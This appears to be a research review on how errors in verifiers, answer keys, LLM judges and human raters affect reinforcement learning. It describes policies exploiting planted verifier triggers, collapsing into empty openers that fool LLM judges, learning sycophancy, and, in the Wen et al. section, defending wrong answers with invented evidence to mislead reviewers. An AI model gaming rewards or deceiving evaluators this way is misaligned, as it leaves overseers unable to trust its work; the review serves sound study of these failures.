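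Suppose the right answer is 79.637 and a policy's answers fall up to 3 above or below the value it aims for. A symmetric 10% tolerance accepts anything from 71.67 to 87.60. The policy is safest aiming at the middle of that range, which is the right answer, but it then always gets the reward and earns nothing more by becoming more accurate. If the verifier accepts only the upper half of the range, a policy that aims at the right answer falls short and loses its reward about half the time. A policy that aims about 4 too high always gets the reward, so the verifier rewards overestimating.

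### Triggers that pay only sometimes

The "python" verifier did much less damage when it accepted wrong code answers only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen started to collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the trigger, and both learned almost as well as with the exact verifier.

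Egashira and colleagues report this result without explaining it. The low conditional advantage that Gupta and Joshi propose as the cause can't explain it, because conditional advantage depends only on the exact verifier's rewards and doesn't change with how often the faulty verifier gives a reward. Comparing average rewards gives a better explanation. If code answers are never correct and the faulty verifier accepts half of them, their average reward is 0.5. Ordinary attempts average more than that once the policy gets over half of them right. Qwen starts at about 21%, so code receives more reward at first, but the model reaches 53% merely by sampling less randomly. A little training could therefore take it past 50% while code is still rare.

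Correctness also still affects the reward among code answers. A correct one always earns 1, while a wrong one earns 0.8 or 0.5 on average. If the trigger always earns the reward, that difference disappears, and training no longer pushes the policy back toward correct answers.

Another way to restore the difference is to use the exact verifier occasionally. When Egashira's team used it for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it for every second step, since one in ten only slowed the collapse a little. In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, so the advantages in its steps were all zero and the policy learned only from the exact steps. This method repairs a plateau with few exact checks, but the faulty verifier's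 reward would look nearly perfect throughout.

### How far the sums generalise

Whether a verifier's errors harm training depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But its accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses, at every tolerance tested except 0.01%. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

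The results held up across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they come mostly from small models on one simple task with planted errors. A planted trigger is a single word or rule that always works, and faults in real verifiers may be harder for a model to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by C. Zhang in which faulty unit tests accepted some wrong programs. The faults raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. These errors were also systematic, but the policy apparently found no habit that triggered them across many problems. Length was similarly hard to exploit in Egashira's runs. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the policies mostly failed to hit the range reliably, and the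 usual result was a delay.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An answer key can also contain systematic errors. Zhu and Kang study this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with a data set of mathematics problems built for *Spurious Rewards*, in which the answer key consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong. Checking the set with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, they found that at least 16.4% of these answers were correct. These had usually been marked wrong because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys.

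The policy trained on incorrect answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on newer competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so it learned only the answer format from the incorrect keys. When the policy had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

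Applying the formula for random errors to one question at a time helps explain this. If the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate is 1. The false-positive rate *a* is the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the key, so *J* = 1 − *a* − 1 = −*a*. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 20% of the time, its most common wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers 40% of the time. If the key is the most common wrong answer, it matches half of the wrong answers and *J* = −0.5. If the key is a mistake that the policy makes 1% of the time, *J* is about −0.01 and the policy learns almost nothing from the question.

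Training can also make the error worse. If the favourite's share rises to 80% and the right answer's falls to 5%, *J* drops to −0.84. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". In their runs, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers. Its answers also became less varied.

Corrections for random errors can't fix answer keys that match the policy's most common mistakes. If half the keys are right (*J* = 1) and half match those mistakes (*J* = −0.5), the average is 0.25, and the policy still learns something. But a correction based on average error rates treats all questions alike, so the questions with wrong keys still train the policy towards its mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's runs, neither Cai's forward correction, given the true error rates, nor four other variants of GRPO helped consistently.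 With 50% wrong keys, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the claim that training tolerates 40% flipped rewards by arguing that the two findings concern different kinds of noise. That explains why the corrections fail, but the measured losses are closer than one would expect from the papers' titles. Lv's policy lost about 4 points on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and Zhu and Kang's lost more than 3 with 50% wrong answer keys. Flipping is the harsher error, since *J* is −1 on every flipped question.

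The larger difference is in the baseline. Lv's loss looks small next to a rise from 5%, but much of that rise probably came from learning the answer format. Zhu and Kang's baseline is a format-only policy. Correct answer keys add only about 9 points to its score, so a loss of 3 points is about a third of what the keys contribute. Their comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for accurate labels.

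One of their results doesn't fit the formula. When they replaced the keys with random integers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, although *J* was close to zero and the policy should only have drifted. Rare lucky matches may explain the drop. In a group of 16 answers, a single rewarded one gets an advantage of +3.87, so a few such matches can change the policy a lot.

Zhu and Kang also tested human errors by correcting 372 of 600 items sampled from a data set of questions paired with database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones, and the forward correction again gave no consistent improvement. These wrong labels didn't come from the model, so matching the model's own mistakes can't be the only way wrong labels do harm.

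### Judges that approve empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an unplanned collapse during training. Their verifier was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which saw the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with openers such as "Thought process:" and no reasoning or result after them. The verifier accepted these answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as that one phrase.

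Zhao's team then gave ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. For most of the judges, they also measured agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
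|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

As a judge of answers, Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts empty answers more than four times as often. Testing it on ordinary answers can't reveal this fault, because they all attempt the question. A policy comes across the fault during training because it produces answers that nobody would think to include in a test.

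The last two judges in the table both started as Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM is an existing judge trained on 160,000 judged answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B on the same data plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training as a judge, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors.

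Other defences were less reliable. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its acceptance of empty answers on school-level word problems from 13% to 88%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on the same problems from 88% to zero, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions.

Zhao's team tested their new judge only on a fixed list of phrases, but a policy in training can search for others. Gupta and Joshi report a study by T.-L. Li, Y. Wu and H. Liu in which five of ten runs trained on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Training the judge to reject the phrases prevented such collapses, but a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

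### Preference errors that depend on behaviour

When people compare two clips of a robot, their mistakes reach the policy through a reward model. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) examines mistakes that depend on what the clips show. The researchers reversed 10–40% of a scripted rater's labels according to various rules, then trained policies with RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built to filter out randomly flipped labels.

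RIME measures how strongly a label conflicts with the reward model as −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the reward model gives to the labelled choice. If the reward model is 95% sure that clip A is better, a correct label scores 0.05 and a flipped one scores 3.0, so the flip is easy to spot. If it is only 55% sure, the two scores are 0.60 and 0.80, so the filter can hardly detect errors concentrated on pairs like this.

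The table shows the average total reward per episode with 30% of labels reversed.

| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly for pairs that differ in joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Mostly for similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Where the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| For similar clips where it is also uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |

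On HalfCheetah, errors on uncertain pairs did far more damage than random ones, and at a 40% error rate the policy learned almost nothing. On Walker, the same errors did less damage than random ones. The Quadruped results suggest more damage, but they vary so much over five runs that most of the differences could be chance. The most damaging rules are rather artificial, because they use the learner's own reward model to choose which labels to reverse. Real raters would make the same errors only if the pairs that confuse the reward model also confuse people.

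Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, and concluded that these often do better. RIME missed first place in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so the HalfCheetah result supports the conclusion, but RIME did better than that baseline on Walker and Quadruped.

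Labels whose errors depend on behaviour can also be easier to learn from than labels with random errors at the same rate. Li's team used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the rater for a task in which the policy balances a pole on a cart. The model picked the worse image 46% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet the policy trained on its labels scored −201, while one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly matters. When the pole was clearly more upright in one image, its labels were usually right.

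## The errors human raters make

The vision-language model's labels showed that a rater's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do. The harm also depends on whether the errors are random or are shared errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Human feedback contains both kinds, and the usual checks detect random errors much more easily.

### Three checks on raters

The easiest check is to give two people the same pair of answers and count how often they make the same choice. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers agreed about two thirds of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers agreed 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues,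 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a large public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, and reports that the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time.

When raters disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether they made mistakes or wanted different things, and when they agree, they may still be wrong. Suppose 30% of pairs contain a wrong answer that sounds so confident that 90% of raters choose it, while on all other pairs 90% of raters choose correctly. Any two raters will then agree on 82% of pairs. If their errors were independent, that would imply an error rate of 10%. In fact, 34% of their labels are wrong (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9).

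Asking the same person twice helps separate random slips from lasting differences between raters. Suppose raters repeat their own choice 82% of the time but match one another only 66% of the time. A 10% slip rate would explain the 82%. At that rate, two people who share a view would match 82% of the time, and two people with opposite views would match 18% of the time because one of them slipped. The 66% then implies that raters share a view on about three quarters of pairs (0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66).

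Repeating items has weaknesses too. Raters may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They may also misread the task in the same way both times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to judge a whole data set, but it gives only a rough estimate for any one rater. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate of giving the same answer twice is 82% will score below 75% or above 90% about a quarter of the time.

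Only questions with known answers can expose a mistake that all the raters share. Ibarz's team could check their contractors' judgements against the game's score, and found that they misjudged 5–10% of clips. But developers collect human feedback mainly for requests that have no known answer, so they have to assume that raters who do well on the test questions are just as hard to fool on those requests.

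### Conflicting scores from the same person

Few preference data sets include deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They used PRISM, a data set in which people talked with chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. A small language model converted each prompt into a vector, and the researchers paired prompts from the same person if the prompts' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They counted a pair as conflicting if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs.

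I don't think this figure can serve as an error rate, because the procedure pairs scores by matching their prompts, although people were scoring the replies. Each PRISM conversation opens with up to four models answering the same prompt, and the participant scores every answer. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs from their opening answers alone. That is close to the 43,933 pairs in the larger of the study's two counts, 54.9% of which conflict. Much of the apparent inconsistency may be people liking one answer better than another, which is what the researchers had asked them to judge.

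The smaller count has 683 pairs, and 136 of them (20%) conflict. Only 65 of those 136 had identical replies, and in 44 the prompt, reply and model were all the same. These 44 are much better evidence of unreliable scoring. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri's team attribute 25 of the 44 conflicts to "non-attitudes", where the rater has no real view and gives a score only because the task requires one. They attribute another 14 to views that people construct on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. They attribute four conflicts to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These categories depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable preference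 about a greeting. The scores may also depend on the other replies on the screen, since a plain greeting might get 100 beside three failures and much less beside three better replies.

The team ran a second analysis on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare, and a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But the researchers judged four of the seven pairs to differ in harm, and in 106 of the 240 cases the rater had given the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

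The other three pairs make the same request in different words, yet 17% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. These conflicts matter if they don't cancel out across raters. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. For two requests to override a reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding raters would remove the error in the first case. In the second, the wording shifted the group's average, so adding raters would only give a more precise measure of that shift.

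Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Their index compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will therefore look inconsistent. The index may partly measure discernment, so using it to filter raters is risky.

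### What a flag for noise means

Published estimates of noise in preference data usually come from software. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the open-source program Cleanlab on five data sets. Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the remaining labels, and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction.

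| Data set | Basis of the labels | Labels flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, judged by people and a model | 1.4 |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness scores from people | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall scores from GPT-4 | 6.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People's choices between two replies | 39.0 |
| SHP | Votes for replies on Reddit | 47.8 |

Pan and colleagues call the flagged labels only potentially noisy, so the table does not establish that 39% of HH-RLHF is wrong. The jump between the third and fourth rows suggests that the format of the data may explain some of the flags. The first three sets score each reply separately, while the last two record which of two replies did better. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons, so the program apparently evaluated each reply without the one it was compared with. If a rater correctly chose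 the less bad of two poor replies, a classifier that sees only the chosen reply will predict that it lost, and the program may flag the label. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict half the labels in a perfectly labelled set, which is close to the 47.8% flagged in SHP.

Even a good classifier can't distinguish a mistake from a minority view. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two replies and 40% the longer, a classifier that learns the majority's preference will contradict 40% of the labels, although nobody made a mistake. Such a classifier, like RIME's filter, will also tend to miss mistakes that most raters share, and may flag the careful raters' labels instead.

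Developers may delete the labels that the software flags. Pan's training method ignores as large a share of the data as Cleanlab flags. The experiments used the three data sets with low flag rates and added random label flips, a kind of error that such a filter is well suited to handle. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard nearly two labels in five.

### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

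Raters are sometimes right to prefer long answers, which often contain more information. But this preference can dominate training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that measured only length, and got most of the improvement that a learned reward model produced. They measured improvement with simulated raters, which may favor length more than people do.

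Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers with varying assertiveness and asked people to mark the factual errors. People noticed fewer errors in the more assertive answers. Letting tone affect the count is an error in the strict sense, because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on its tone.

People also like to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that a reply's agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors of people's choices in HH-RLHF. In a separate test with common misconceptions, people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception to one that corrected it.

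All three features probably resemble the trigger "Certainly" more than the trigger "python", because longer and more confident answers may well be better on average at the start of training.

### Training on approval can make people less accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They chose two tasks that have known answers but are hard to judge quickly: answering questions about long passages, from the QuALITY data set, and solving programming problems, from the APPS data set. They trained a model on each task with a standard RLHF procedure. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer from an original or trained model was correct, and the researchers compared those verdicts with the known answers.

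People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task. The models defended wrong answers on the reading task with invented or carefully selected evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried. No one had trained the models to deceive, so Wen's team call the effect unintended sophistry. A classifier that can detect deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity did not reliably detect this kind.

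The effect on the reward can be large. Suppose raters at first accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that *J* = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the rate for wrong answers then rises by 18.3 points, *J* falls to 0.32, and the reward distinguishes right from wrong about a third less well, even though the raters and their skills haven't changed. An error rate measured before training is therefore out of date by the end, as it was for the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python".

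The share of correct answers didn't rise, which counts against the innocent explanation that training fixed the obvious mistakes and left only subtle ones that people find harder to catch. The time limit is a more serious reservation, because people who could read the whole passage at leisure, or run many tests on a program, would presumably accept fewer wrong answers. But paid raters usually work under time pressure too, so the limit isn't unrealistic.

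The same tendency has appeared in deployment, though without a controlled comparison. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

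OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the other results. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same approval that the new reward was increasing. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons.

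A user who asks a chatbot about their own business plan has a stake in the answer, so their thumbs-up may reflect how the reply made them feel. A paid rater judging a stranger's plan has less reason to prefer flattery.

### When hard comparisons go wrong more often

The corrections for random flips assume a single error rate for all comparisons. People surely make more mistakes comparing two long proofs than two short greetings. The Bradley–Terry model partly allows for this, since it predicts less consistent choices when the scores are close. But a comparison can be hard even when one answer is much better, for instance when a single wrong step makes a long proof invalid.

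Suppose one proof deserves a score 3 points higher than another, so that 95% of careful readers would choose it, but the proofs are so hard to read that 40% of labels are flipped. Only 59% of labels then favour the better proof, and the fitted gap is 0.37. For two short replies with a true gap of 1 and a flip rate of 5%, the fitted gap is 0.89. The reward model therefore gives the larger gap to the short replies, and training on it will push a policy more towards better short replies than towards sound proofs. If the flip rate were the same for every comparison, all the gaps would shrink but their order would not change.

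Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single flip rate ε with a separate rate for each comparison *x*:

$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + w_0)}}$$

The features *h*(*x*) describe how long the two answers are, how predictable their wording is under the policy, and how far apart the policy scores them. The method learns the weights *w* and *w*<sub>0</sub> while training the policy with a version of DPO.

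In Xu's method, the estimated flip rate changes how much each label counts. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that are least likely under the policy. If the policy gives the labelled winner only a 10% chance of being better, the label has a weight of 0.9. Xu's method reduces this weight to 0.21 when the estimated flip rate is 20%, and to zero when it is 50%. Above 50%, the method trains the policy towards the answer that the rater rejected.

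In a test on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained in this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly. Ordinary DPO reached 51.9%, and two corrections that assume a single flip rate reached 53.9% and 47.7%. The difference in written answers was smaller. The model's answers beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO.

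Xu's team introduced the errors artificially. They scored each pair with a formula of the same type as the one their method fits, and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. This made the pattern unusually easy to learn, even though they gave the method only the features based on length. Without added flips, the method still ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its written answers were no better.

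The estimated flip rate is hard to interpret on real data. A 60–40 split on long pairs could come from real disagreement or from a 40% flip rate, and one label per pair isn't enough to tell which. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges quickly, but only if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct. Repeated labels or known answers would supply some of the missing information.

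Raters could also report how clear each choice was. People use numerical scales for this inconsistently, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the reward model should score A and B further apart than C and D. This would help with close calls, where raters know they are unsure. It can't help when raters miss an error that invalidates a proof, because they may feel quite certain about the wrong choice.

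### Tasks where nobody can check the judgement

The experiments by Wen's team were possible because someone knew the right answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what happens when no one does. It examines the plan to have AI systems do research on making more advanced AI safe. The paper calls a task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what a bus looks like, but they recognise one in a photograph. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system that no one can safely test.

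They argue that training on human approval for such tasks rewards whatever people approve of, including errors people don't notice. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they catch, so a growing share of those left are ones they miss. Approval then no longer shows that the work is correct. They note that scientists also misjudge evidence, citing the long acceptance of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but if people wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe and deploy it, it may cause harm before anyone corrects the error.

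Human raters can also make errors when they combine evidence. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer who checks the studies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

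Developers can respond by selecting and training better judges, designing tools that point reviewers to the decisions that matter, or having experts criticise one another's judgements in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues support these measures but expect them to fall short on the hardest tasks. They have more hope for methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate and asking a person to settle a single disputed point. Some of those smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and someone has to combine them correctly. Developers can also train on easier tasks and rely on the skill to transfer to harder ones, but that transfer is difficult to verify when no one can mark the harder tasks.

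A sceptic could also object that Ghafouri and colleagues include a task in their category only if human judgement of it is systematically wrong, which makes it true by definition that human feedback will mislead on it. That leaves open how many tasks belong in the category, and they support their answer mainly with examples from science and from current models' mistakes. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and such cases may make up much of what people ask of an assistant.

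Bowkis's team suggest experiments that could help to settle this. In one, novices would give feedback on questions that only experts can judge, and the experts' verdicts would serve as the hidden true reward. Another would use finished research projects too recent to be in the model's training data, so that the experimenters know the results but the model doesn't.

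## When raters disagree and no answer is correct

Two raters can prefer different replies about necklaces without either being wrong, and no expert can settle the matter. This doesn't happen in exact-reward tasks such as sums, where if two people give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

The measures used in the earlier experiments also require a correct answer. A false-positive rate, for example, is meaningless when no answer is wrong. An experimenter can still define a true reward for a group of people, such as the average value they place on an answer or the majority's verdict. But these definitions can rank the same answers differently, and the data don't determine which one to use.

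### Two populations with the same split

As with the two necklace replies, a 70–30 split can come from an uncertain population, in which everyone chooses answer A 70% of the time, or from two camps that are each certain of their answer. If each rater gives only one label, the data look the same in both cases, however many people take part.

Asking each person twice separates them. In the uncertain population, 49% of raters choose A both times, 9% choose B both times, and 42% switch. In the divided population, nobody switches. Real groups fall somewhere in between. If each rater has their own probability *p* of choosing A, and the average of these is *m*, the share who switch is

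$$S = 2\,\big(m(1-m) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\big)$$

With *m* = 0.7 and 20% of raters switching, the variance between raters is 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11, about half of what it would be if raters formed two camps and never switched. The formula assumes that raters don't remember their first choice.

A policy trained to always give A suits the uncertain population reasonably well, but in the divided population it always gives 30% of people the reply they don't want. A policy whose reply depended on who was asking would do better there.

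### What a single reward learns from pooled labels

Developers usually pool everyone's labels and fit one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. With unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, they prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

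$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of labels that favour *a* over *b*. Each answer counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself.

Suppose that 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either B or C by 51 to 49, and every rater prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 0.51 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.33 for C, so the pooled reward puts B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

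| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer (%) | Prediction of the fitted model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 51 | 33 |
| A with C | 51 | 69 |
| B with C | 100 | 82 |

The best fit always matches the sum of each answer's observed win rates, even when the individual predictions are wrong, as all three are here. B's observed win rates against the other two answers add up to 1.49 (0.49 + 1), and so do its predicted ones (0.67 + 0.82). An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answers with higher observed totals must get higher scores. This is the main step in the proof.

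B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49% of people rank A last. But B's lead depends on C, which everyone likes less than B. If the data contained only A and B, A would come first. The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between observed and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. In this example, A comes first only if raters compare A with B about 25 times as often as they compare either one with C. The winner can therefore depend on which drafts the developer sampled.

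Raters can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, A's average win rate against the others stays at 51%, while C's rises to 50% and B's falls to 49%, so A comes first.

The pooled ranking can conflict with both the majority and the average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer *b* is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone. Answer *a* has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 and 2) and beats each of the other answers in a majority vote. Yet *b* ranks first, with a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for *a*. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the trained policy achieves. For a policy that always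 gives *b*, the distortion is 6/2.8, or about 2.1.

The loss arises because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for university applicants, most of whom are well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a few badly need the information. Training on everyone's pooled labels teaches the assistant to leave it out. They also warn against the opposite error of giving full weight to strong feelings, which gives people with extreme views the most influence.

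### What pairwise labels can identify

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for pooled labels to rank answers by average utility. Each answer's utility must vary around its average in the same way, independently of the others, and the differences must be symmetric enough that an answer with a higher average wins more than half the time. Ordinary noise in people's judgements might come close to meeting this condition. The condition fails when people either love or hate one answer and everyone finds the other acceptable.

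Without such a condition, no method can recover the average from single comparisons. Suppose half of one population values B at 3 more than A and the other half values it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 more than A and half at 3 less, so A is better by 1 on average. If everyone chooses the option they prefer, both populations split 50–50, so their labels can't show which option is better on average.

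Pukdee and colleagues give an exact test of whether pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. The odds must multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. The 51–49 example fails badly because B always beats C, yet A beats C by only 51 to 49. But passing the test doesn't make the scores average utilities. With only two answers, the model always fits, including for the two populations just described.

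Results on recovering hidden groups of raters seem to conflict. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify these groups and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. But according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a mixture of two groups can be identified, apart from exceptional cases, if there are at least five answers and raters compare every pair.

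Counting the unknowns helps explain the second result. When two groups judge *n* answers, each group has *n* − 1 unknown score differences, and the groups' relative size adds one more unknown. There is one preference share per pair of answers, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. Four answers therefore give six shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine. The result also needs exactly two groups, each following the Bradley–Terry formula, and accurate shares for all ten pairs. But preference data for language models often have only one labelled pair per prompt.

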